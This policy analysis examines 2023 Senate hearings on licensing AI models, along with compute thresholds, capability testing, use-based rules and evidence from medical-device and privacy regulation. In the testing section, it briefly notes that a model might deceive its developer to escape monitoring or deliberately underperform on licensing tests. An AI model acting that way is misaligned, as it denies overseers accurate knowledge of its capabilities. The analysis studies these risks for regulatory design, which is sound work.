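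Welch proposed much broader licensing than Altman did. "You don't build an AI system without getting a license", he said, and he also wanted independent testing. He gave no threshold below which developers could build without a license. He recognized that regulation could become too cumbersome and asked the witnesses what dangers to avoid, but he did not narrow his proposal in response to their answers.

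Durbin, who chaired the full committee, doubted that the Senate was suited to regulating AI, because its founders had designed it to slow things down. He could not recall large companies coming to senators to "plead with us to regulate them". He hoped that Congress would create "a great US agency", but noted that the agency would have no authority over AI from abroad. He did not mention licenses. When he described what the companies seemed to be asking for, he spoke of liability standards and IBM's precision regulation.

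Booker also argued for an agency without proposing licenses. He dismissed calls for a six-month AI pause because nobody could enforce one and the companies were in a race. He noted that industries had resisted even reasonable rules such as seat-belt laws, and he wanted "rules of the road" for AI that would make companies take safety measures. A license that only the largest companies could obtain might worsen the concentration of power he feared, and he did not say how he would weigh that against safety.

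### Doubtful or undecided

Kennedy asked the May witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it in a way that hurt the technology, and that there was probably a "berserk wing" of the AI community that could use it, deliberately or not, to kill everyone. He did not choose between the second assumption, which is a reason to hold back, and the third, which is a reason to act.

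When Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, Kennedy called it a good suggestion but wasn't sure he agreed with it. Kennedy didn't comment on the merits of the licensing agency Altman proposed, but asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it. Altman, whose company expected to need a license, said he loved his current job and evidently offered to recommend other people, although the transcript runs the two speakers together at that point.

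By September, Kennedy had decided that Congress should start small. He said at that month's hearing, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript, that senators were "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looks as if somebody designed it on purpose. He expected Congress to take "baby steps". His own first step was a bill with Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat (the transcript garbles his name). It would give consumers the right to know when a "robot" had generated what they were seeing and who owned it. The owner would have to disclose these facts but would not need anyone's permission.

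In May, Hirono had doubts about licensing something as vast as AI, but she did not oppose it. IBM had proposed regulating uses of AI, and she thought Congress would probably have to do much more than that. She agreed with Altman that human-level AI would need serious treatment, and concluded that a licensing scheme would need a lot of thought.

Hirono was no closer to endorsing licensing in September. She said that AI was everywhere and that other regulatory schemes already covered some of the activities that used it, so a new law might have unintended consequences. She asked what avoiding "half measures" would mean for such a technology. Most of her questions were about disinformation after the fires on Maui, including messages that told residents not to sign up for federal disaster aid. Smith suggested using AI to detect such campaigns and persuading countries to treat them as off limits,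 neither of which involved a license.

Ossoff asked the most precise questions about licensing, including who would hold the license, but did not say whether he supported it. In September he told Dally that Congress would have to define what was "subject to a licensing arrangement or wherever we land". He also asked Smith whether the law should cover whichever models were the most powerful at a given moment, or every model above a fixed level of capability. A model could drop out of the scheme under the first rule once better ones appeared, while the number of models that needed a license would keep growing under the second. Smith called this one of the critical questions and said people in industry, government and universities were still working on it.

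Ossoff also shared Hartzog's worry that enforcement would require surveillance on an enormous scale, and he saw a danger to privacy in that.

### No position on licensing

Klobuchar, Blackburn, Padilla and Coons took no position on licensing at the May or September hearing. Each focused on a narrower or different problem.

Klobuchar concentrated on elections. She and her staff had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet it wrote directed voters to an invented address on Elm Street. On the day of the September hearing, she, Hawley, Coons and Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. She also wanted news organizations to be able to negotiate payment from AI companies that used their work.

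Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had told ChatGPT to write a song in the style of Garth Brooks, and asked whether OpenAI would get musicians' consent and pay them. She also wanted a national privacy law. She said she had asked ChatGPT whether Congress should regulate AI and received a balanced list of pros and cons. In September she discussed Smith's "know your customer" rules with him, but these were duties for companies already doing business, and she did not connect them with a license.

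Padilla, a California Democrat, asked at the May hearing how well language models worked in languages other than English. He feared that AI companies would neglect those languages, as social media companies had when moderating content.

Coons had complained that existing agencies lacked money and legal powers, but he did not ask for a new one. He asked Altman whether giving a model a set of written principles, a method known as constitutional AI, would be more effective than training it on examples of harmful content. He also wanted an international body that could establish basic facts about AI, as the United Nations climate panel does for global warming.

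### How Blumenthal and Hawley came to licensing

Blumenthal's opening statement in May contained much of the later framework. He wanted companies to test their systems, let independent researchers examine them and disclose known risks. He proposed restrictions or bans on the most dangerous uses. He also wanted companies and their clients to be liable for harm, and thought that making them answer for their decisions could be "the most powerful tool of all". He did not mention a license or a new agency.

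By the end of the hearing, he was discussing both, with some skepticism. He said that for every success in government regulation, one could think of five failures, and he applied this to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) too. He then warned that companies would outmaneuver a weak agency, and said Congress would have to make hard decisions about how to fit the rules to the risks. But he also said that Congress's slow pace might be a reason to create an agency.

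In September he defended the licensing regime against unnamed colleagues who believed existing law was enough. He said the country already had laws on airline safety and drug safety, yet nobody would argue that cars and medical devices therefore needed no specific protections. This is a good argument for new rules but a weaker one for a new regulator. The FDA oversees both drugs and medical devices, so his example shows that an existing agency can take on a new kind of product, as Montgomery wanted.

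He had not decided what powers the new body should have, and he asked Smith what it would need and whether the licensing regime would be sufficient. Later in the hearing, he criticized the Federal Election Commission for weak enforcement and said that an AI regulator would need strong authority, enough resources and the will to act. He still had his worry from May, but he now treated it as a problem to solve in designing the agency.

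Hawley objected more definitely in May. He said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and that this had been the pattern for a hundred years. He allowed that an AI agency might be different, but proposed an alternative: "Why don't we just let people sue you?"

Senator Josh Hawley wanted Congress to create a federal right of action, which would let people harmed by generative AI sue in federal court, alone or in a class action, over harms such as false medical or election information. He suggested that Congress could also state that Section 230 did not protect generative AI. He expected the threat of lawsuits to change companies' behavior before anyone sued, and asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion.

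Altman thought people could already sue OpenAI under other laws, and said clearer laws would be good. (Hendrix's rush transcript prints this reply, and Altman's answer about a pause, under Hawley's name.) Marcus was more doubtful about relying on lawsuits. He said they can take a decade or more and that the law had gaps, especially for mass-produced misinformation. Hawley asked whether the courts would really be slower than Congress. Marcus said that in some ways they would, but he did not want to rule out lawsuits as one tool among several.

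Four months later, Hawley had signed a framework with licenses and an independent oversight body. It also included what he had asked for in May: private lawsuits, an end to any Section 230 protection for AI, and rules meant to prevent regulatory capture. Hawley seems to have moved further than Blumenthal, because Blumenthal had wanted liability from the start. The two senators may have struck a bargain, with each accepting the other's preferred remedy, but neither described it that way.

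Combining the two remedies has practical advantages. If companies captured the agency, people could still sue, and if lawsuits took too long, the agency could act first. The two could also conflict, since a company sued over a licensed model might cite the license as evidence that it had been careful.

At the September hearing, Hawley did not explain his change of view. He questioned Smith about children and chatbots, workers who might lose their jobs, and Microsoft's business in China. When Smith brought up licensing, Hawley went back to asking for an immediate promise about children. His signature on the framework is therefore better evidence of his support for licensing than anything he said there.

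### Where the framework's ideas came from

At the end of the September hearing, Blumenthal said he could tie the framework's proposals to specific comments by Altman and other witnesses, but he did not do so. The table compares the main proposals with similar statements from the hearings.

| Proposal in the framework | Closest statement at the hearings | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for developers of models like GPT-4 | Altman in May; Bengio and Russell in July | Inference, though Blumenthal named Altman as a source of ideas |
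| Licenses for models used in high-risk situations | Montgomery in May, on stricter rules for riskier uses | Partly documented: Blumenthal credited her in May with the point about fitting rules to risks |
| Conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator | Hawley and Marcus in May, on regulatory capture | Inference |
| Private lawsuits and no Section 230 protection | Hawley's proposal and Blumenthal's opening statement in May | The senators' own ideas |
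| Disclosure of a model's data and limits | Blumenthal's opening statement in May; Montgomery and Marcus agreed | Blumenthal raised disclosure before any witness spoke |
| Export controls on chips and models | Amodei in July, on the supply of chips | Inference; the government already restricted some chip exports |
| "Safety brakes" for high-risk AI | Smith in September | Inference; Smith testified after the framework came out |

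The senators extended Altman's proposed license to models already on the market. For risky uses, they required a license in addition to the lighter duties Montgomery wanted. Their framework combined approaches that OpenAI and IBM had presented as alternatives.

It is less clear whether the senators took the idea of "safety brakes" from Smith. Blumenthal mentioned earlier conversations with him, so the phrase may have come from Smith. But Smith meant an emergency shut-off, whereas the senators meant consumer protections such as human review.

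No senator at the May or September hearing argued, as IBM's Montgomery had, that existing agencies should regulate AI without a new one. Hawley and Kennedy were wary of a new regulator for other reasons. Hawley worried that companies might control it, and Kennedy worried that Congress might design it badly.

### Licensing in Congress after the hearings

Congress did not turn the framework into law. Among senators outside the subcommittee, Ted Cruz became a prominent opponent of prior approval, which he discussed with Altman in May 2025. Cruz did, however, want federal rules to prevent what he called a chaotic patchwork of state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

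By September 2026, Cruz was discussing a bill with Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a plan under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also debating a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model. A duty to take reasonable steps is closer to the "reasonable care" standard that Montgomery supported in 2023 than to a license, because a developer would not necessarily need permission before each release. President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules.

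That same week, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the two senators' own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that it was still unclear how the new Congress would approach AI.

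Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposed going well beyond the 2023 framework. Her plan, which she had not yet introduced as a bill, would make every AI company obtain a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and high-risk systems would need separate approval before release. The plan does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), so it leaves open Ossoff's 2023 question about who would need a license.

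*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, as of December 4, 2026, Congress had three main proposals on frontier AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would have government evaluators test models before developers used them even internally. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

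## Can the law say which models need a license?

Microsoft's Brad Smith wanted licenses for the most capable models, but he said at the September hearing that "Who needs a license?" was one of the hard questions. One hard case he raised was a university researcher's small open-source model that does only four things but could help someone create a virus. A license for the most capable models would probably miss it. Smith also did not want a license that only a few big companies could get, or one that people had to get for work that didn't need it.

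A law that regulates uses doesn't have to specify which models it covers. If a bank must test its lending software for bias, that duty applies whatever model the software runs on. But a law that licenses models has to define which ones need a license, and developers need to know whether theirs do. Altman had described two ways to define them to Ossoff, one based on computation and one on capabilities, and governments have since tried both.

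### Measuring a model by its computation

A short formula gives a good estimate of the computation that goes into training a language model:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer uses two operations per parameter to multiply it by a number and add the result to a running total. It then uses about four more per parameter to work backward through the model and calculate how to adjust each one. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

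GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares this figure with those for two of Meta's open-weight models and with the two thresholds that later appeared in law, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Compared with 10²⁵ | Compared with 10²⁶ |
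|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ | 32 times below | 317 times below |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 12 times below | 119 times below |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times above | 2.6 times below |

Meta's own figure for Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8 × 10²⁵, which matches the estimate.

This measure's main advantage is that developers can calculate it before training, from two numbers they have to choose anyway. It therefore suits a license to train, which they would need before there was a model to test.

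The formula also shows why Smith's example is hard. If the researcher's model has 7 billion parameters and is trained on 2 trillion tokens, its training takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the higher threshold. A legislature could lower the threshold enough to cover this model, but the law would then also cover GPT-3 and many harmless models.

### The lines in later laws

President Biden set the first of these compute thresholds on October 30, seven weeks after Smith testified, when he signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the order's threshold as 10²⁶ FLOP and the European Union's as 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York later chose 10²⁶ as well.

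| Rule | Line | What a developer above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Report training runs, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 15 days; larger companies also publish a safety framework | In force |
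| New York's RAISE Act | The same two lines | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents; larger companies also file a disclosure statement | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Biden's order required reports from developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the order also covered very large computing clusters, those capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

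European law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Article 51* shows. The company then has duties under Article 55, quoted in *GPAI models*, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose such a risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

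New York's law comes closest to a license. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and three people to contact. The company must renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This is registration rather than licensing, because the disclosure section sets no safety standard that the model has to meet.

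The July version of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, also draws its line at 10²⁶, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill's licenses go to the outside organizations that check the largest developers. The government could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

Smith's researcher would have no obligations under either state law. The model uses too little computation to be covered, and it does only four things, whereas both laws cover only models "designed for generality of output", a phrase in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, whatever the size of the model. California's legislators knew that the computation threshold left a gap. They wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or behind the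 frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future and might then need more legislation.

Biden's order had partly closed the gap. It set a second, much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A small model built to design viruses might have crossed that threshold, but it would not have applied to a small language model that had learned the same things from laboratory manuals. California and New York did not adopt the lower threshold.

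An imprecise threshold does less harm in a reporting law than in a licensing law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold splits companies into two groups. If a reporting threshold wrongly covers a harmless model, its developer has some extra paperwork. Under a licensing law, the same error could keep the product off the market while a regulator examines it. The existing laws show that legislators can write a compute threshold, but they provide little evidence about whether one is accurate enough to decide who needs a license.

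### Why the line doesn't stay put

Two trends make it hard to keep a compute threshold fixed, and they call for opposite corrections. The first is that training runs keep getting bigger. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computation used to train the leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer would go from the computation used for Llama 3.1 to 10²⁶ operations in about eight months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would pass 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would pass 10²⁶. Smith had called models like GPT-4 fairly easy to regulate because there were so few. One company can make many models, so there could be fewer than 81 license holders, but a regulator that examines each model would have far more work than he described.

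Algorithms also keep improving, so a given ability takes less computation each year. If efficiency doubled annually, as Amodei estimated in 2023, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in late 2026, well under the American threshold.

A legislature that wants to cover only the leading developers should therefore raise the threshold over time, and one that wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should lower it. Ossoff had put this choice to Smith in September, and the later laws differ on it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise the threshold but doesn't mention lowering it. California tells its Department of Technology to recommend definitions that keep up with the frontier. The EU tells the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary and gives "algorithmic improvements" as an example, which would be a reason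 to lower it.

Developers can also get around the count through distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. California's definition counts the computation used in a model's original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention the computation behind another model whose answers served as training data.

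New York's law originally covered distilled models if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended definition is clearer but covers fewer models, because it has no such clause. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

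A license based on training computation would not cover the computation a model uses after training. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make a thousand attempts at a problem and keep the best one. Each token it writes takes roughly two operations per parameter. Two people running identical copies of a model can get quite different performance, depending on how much computation each uses. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines which ways of governing this stage are feasible.

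A regulator mostly has to rely on developers to report how much computation they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical way to verify that a company had reported its computation accurately or disclosed every relevant training run.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines several ways around the thresholds and proposes fixes. It argues that compute is still a useful measure because it easily, if imperfectly, identifies potentially dangerous systems for regulators to examine more closely. That is a good argument for using compute as a first filter. A licensing scheme could use it to decide which developers must submit to tests, then use the tests to decide who gets a license. But Smith's model would never be tested, and for everyone else the scheme would depend on the quality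 of the tests.

### Can tests find dangerous capabilities?

Legislators have mostly avoided writing capability thresholds into law. California and New York require large developers to define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, publish their approach and follow it, so the thresholds can differ between companies.

The federal government also tried to set a capability threshold in June 2026, in President Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order called for classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it was a "covered frontier model". The order did not define that term but gave agencies 60 days to do so. Companies could then volunteer to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. Because the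 tests are classified, a developer may struggle to predict whether its model will qualify. This uncertainty matters little in a voluntary scheme, but an applicant for a license would want to know the standard.

The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the government has restricted a model for its capabilities without a licensing law that defined which models to restrict.

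If a model completes a dangerous task in a capability test, the testers know it can do it, but a failure is inconclusive because they may have asked badly, stopped too soon, or not given it the right tools. Someone else may succeed after release, particularly with an open-weight model that anyone can train further. Nobody can directly test for the worst dangers, either. Testers can't ask a volunteer to make a pathogen, so they use substitutes such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks, and then judge how well the results reflect the actual danger.

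Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After testing, it had not determined that the model crossed the threshold, but it could not rule that out, as it had for earlier models. It released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution. A company can do that on its own authority, but a licensing agency would need a rule. The rule would have to either refuse every model that might be dangerous or approve models that nobody has shown to be safe.

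A model might also hide what it can do. California's list of serious incidents includes cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. To count, the deception must clearly raise the risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. A model capable of that could presumably also do badly on a licensing test on purpose.

Testing is still useful. A positive result is strong evidence that a model has an ability, and an agency could refuse a license on that basis. But Smith's comparison with airliners roughly requires the agency to certify that a model lacks an ability, which is much harder.

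### Where does a high-risk use begin?

Rules based on how AI is used also have to separate high-risk uses from low-risk ones. Smith told Ossoff that an application was high-risk if it could make a decision affecting, for instance, privacy, civil liberties, or the rights or needs of children. Taken literally, that includes software that draws up a school timetable. Even Dally's examples, a medical procedure and the temperature of a building, can be hard to separate by risk, because the building might be a hospital with a ward for premature babies.

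The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes such a list, but some cases remain unclear. The Act counts software that filters job applications as high-risk. It makes an exception for systems that only carry out a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment, unless they profile people. A program that puts résumés into a standard format probably falls under the exception, while one that ranks applicants does not. A program that writes a short summary of each applicant is harder to classify, because the summary is only preparation for the recruiter's assessment, but a recruiter with 400 applications may read nothing else.

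A company also has some control over how it describes its product's purpose, but it can't dispute the number of operations in a training run. Hirono objected in May that the user chooses the purpose of a general chatbot.

Still, mistakes in a use-based law are usually smaller. If a regulator wrongly leaves résumé summaries off the list, some applicants go unprotected until someone corrects the list. A wrong decision about a model affects every product that uses the model. But a use-based law has no advantage against the hazards in Smith's example, because a person who wants to make a virus won't declare that use.

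### Could a government run the scheme?

Soon after the hearings, legal scholars and computer scientists at Stanford warned in a policy brief, *AI Regulatory Alignment* (Stanford HAI, November 2023), that licensing might be technically or institutionally infeasible. Licensing would need a dedicated agency, clear criteria for who must apply, and standards for evaluating models before they reach the market, and these would take "months, if not years" to establish. The full article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), also examined disclosure, registration and auditing.

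The brief added that many of its concerns also applied to the other three. Legislatures have since adopted disclosure and registration, so such feasibility problems need not prevent regulation, but they do take time to work through. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it the following March, and it takes effect in January 2027. That law mostly requires companies to provide documents, and an agency that had to judge models would need longer.

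Of the three items on the Stanford list, the evaluation standards are the main obstacle, because they depend on research as well as legislation. Crude but usable criteria for who must apply now exist, and legislators could create an agency whenever they had the votes.

### What evidence would settle the question

Much of the disagreement about the threshold is over things researchers could measure, such as how well training compute predicts danger. They could run the same biological and cyber tests on many models trained with more and less than 10²⁶ operations, and count how many the threshold misclassifies. If models below the threshold rarely did well on the dangerous tasks, Smith's example would be a rare exception that a law could handle separately, perhaps with a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. If they often did well, a compute threshold would be a poor basis for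 a license.

Researchers could also measure how reliable the tests are. Several teams could examine the same unreleased model without seeing one another's results. If they disagreed about whether it had crossed a threshold, a license would depend on which team the agency happened to hire. After release, researchers could record any dangerous abilities that users found and every team had missed. To test use-based rules, they could give regulators and companies the same set of products and see how often they agreed on which were high-risk.

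California intends its law, SB 53, to produce some evidence. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe it as a way to learn about the risks before writing further policies, and count the choice of which companies to cover among the early design decisions. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can check. The state's Office of Emergency Services will also start publishing yearly summaries of serious incidents. But developers only have to report incidents involving models above 10²⁶. The law encourages them to report incidents with smaller models, but the summaries may still contain little about the models Smith was worried about.

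## Does licensing shut out smaller competitors?

A license can burden a small company more than a large one. If approval cost every applicant a hypothetical $2 million, a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.02 percent of that revenue on it, while a company with $5 million would spend 40 percent.

Altman and other supporters of licensing wanted to spare small developers. A licensing law could do this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold above which California's SB 53 adds duties.

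| Yearly revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% of revenue | None |
| $100 million | 2% | None |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

A growing startup would lose this exemption only when it could easily afford the fee. But Altman wanted to base the threshold on what a model can do or how much computation went into it, and a startup can reach that kind of threshold much earlier. For example, a startup that earned $5 million a year, had raised $1 billion from investors, and trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would need a license before it had earned anything from the model. The fee would still be 40 percent of its revenue, but only 0.2 percent of the money it had raised.

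Waiting would cost this startup far more than the fee. If it spends $30 million a month on staff and computers, a six-month review could cost it $180 million, or 90 times the fee, unless its staff had other useful work to do. An established rival would have to wait too, but it could pay its bills with income from its older products.

An exemption can also give a company a reason to stay small. Vereckey's *Does regulation hurt innovation?* describes research showing that companies are less likely to innovate if hiring more people would subject them to more regulation. An AI developer might likewise stop a training run just below the threshold.

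By December 2026, the United States had not enacted the kind of licensing for AI models that Altman proposed, so the best evidence on how approval affects competition comes from other products.

### Medical devices

The FDA reviews high-risk medical devices before anyone can sell them, much as a licensing agency would review an AI model before its release, so the comparison is fairly close. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) compared the first company to enter a new device market with those that followed. The first entrants spent 34 percent longer, or 7.2 months more, in the approval process. The paper roughly estimates that a delay this long costs at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

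Small companies were less likely to pioneer new kinds of medical devices. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which describes research using 30 years of FDA data, reports that the share of financially constrained companies was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers. Regulatory delay may not be the only reason, since inventing a new kind of device also takes money.

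The delay arose because the FDA was unsure how to judge the evidence and companies were unsure what evidence to collect, not because the technology was new. After the agency published guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months.

This offers only limited support to the critics of AI licensing. The first applicants for a license to release a frontier model would probably be OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so they would bear the delay while a new agency worked out its tests. A smaller company that applied two years later might find the standards already published. Licensing would most threaten a startup whose product the agency had no tests for, such as a new type of model. At the spending rate in the invented example, an extra 7.2 months could cost that startup $216 million.

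Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the reverse change, when the FDA made approval easier. The agency sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, and approval costs a company $75 million on average. For a Class II device, a company usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which costs $24 million on average. For a Class I device, a company generally only has to register its facility. Both averages come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies.

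Rogers compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move. In the 12 types that went from Class III to Class II, the number of companies entering the device business for the first time rose by 600 percent, from about one per device type every ten years to about seven. Established companies also moved into these markets, at about five times the earlier rate.

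The FDA moved another 56 device types from Class II to Class I, which resembles replacing a license with registration. The number of newcomers making these devices rose by 72 percent, while entry by established companies did not change. Prices for outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32 percent. Across both kinds of change, the largest gains in innovation came from smaller companies with less regulatory experience. This is good evidence that the approval requirement had been holding newcomers back.

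Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly after the first change, and they fell after the second. Rogers attributes part of the improvement to lawsuits. A company could often use FDA clearance as a defense in court, but lost that defense when its product moved to Class I. Safety improved mostly at large companies, which have more to lose in court than a small company that can declare bankruptcy. The result supports IBM's preference for liability, at least for products whose dangers people already understand.

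That condition matters for AI because frontier models are at an early stage, when people are still discovering how they fail. Rogers studied established products, such as soft contact lenses and ventilator tubing, and found that relaxing approval requirements at that early stage can increase both innovation and risk.

An approval costing $75 million would have added about three quarters to the estimated cost of training GPT-4, but it would add 7.5 percent to a training run costing $1 billion. As training gets more expensive, a fixed approval cost keeps fewer companies out of the frontier, because more of them already can't afford the training itself.

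Companies' complaints about approval need some caution. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of Europe's stricter device rules, reports that until 2026 the claim that delays reduce innovation rested largely on manufacturers' own accounts. One of the newer studies is an economic model in which each month of review means one less month of protected sales, because a patent's term starts when the inventor files for it. AI developers depend less on patents, but a language model can lose much of its value within months as better ones appear, so delay could hurt developers in a similar way.

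### Europe's privacy law

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. The law requires companies to limit the personal data they process and to let people see, correct or erase their data. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. They do not need permission to operate. The rules applied to companies of every size at once, so economists could look for effects on competition.

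Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that half as many new apps arrived in the following quarters. The number of successful new apps also fell by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, so the loss was not limited to apps with hardly any users. The remaining apps were less intrusive, as the law intended.

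The researchers also used a model to compare the app market's long-run state with and without the law. They estimated that the law reduced both app use and consumers' gains from apps by about a third. That estimate depends more on the model's assumptions than the app counts do, and it does not include the value of privacy.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. They visited the sites repeatedly during 2018 through a connection that made them appear to be in France. One week after enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent, and the vendor market was 17 percent more concentrated. Sites tended to drop small vendors and keep large ones, especially Google and Facebook.

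Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, which was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues trusted their one-week figures more than the later ones because vendor use had been growing for years and they had no clean comparison group of sites the law didn't affect. The rebound could mean that small vendors adapted, or that websites stopped worrying about the law because regulators issued few fines in 2018.

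The small vendors may have lost business because customers thought a large vendor was legally safer, rather than because the small vendors couldn't afford to comply. The same could happen in AI if a hospital or bank were legally responsible for the model it used. Licensing might help a startup that got a license, since it could show customers the same official approval as OpenAI, but it might hurt an exempt startup that had no such approval.

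Other research found a similar gap between large and small companies. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* cites a study of 61 countries, which found that profits fell by an average of 8 percent and sales by 2 percent at companies heavily exposed to European markets. Small technology companies lost more than the average, while large providers of IT services had no significant decline. Brookings cautions that the effects of regulation are hard to isolate, because other things usually change at the same time.

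One person with a laptop can build an app, so the results for apps and websites are a poor guide to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. They are a better guide to what might happen if the government licensed high-risk uses of AI, as Smith and Dally suggested, because many companies building such products adapt someone else's model and have little money. On this evidence, a broad license for uses could shut out more small companies than a license for a few frontier models, although the startup investors who attacked licensing in 2023 were mostly worried about licenses for models.

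### Can approval help a newcomer?

Customers may hesitate to buy from a company they have never heard of. If a regulator has tested the product, the company's reputation matters less, and a newcomer might sell more than it would in an unregulated market. According to Rogers, this is the main argument of those who think premarket review encourages new companies to enter the market.

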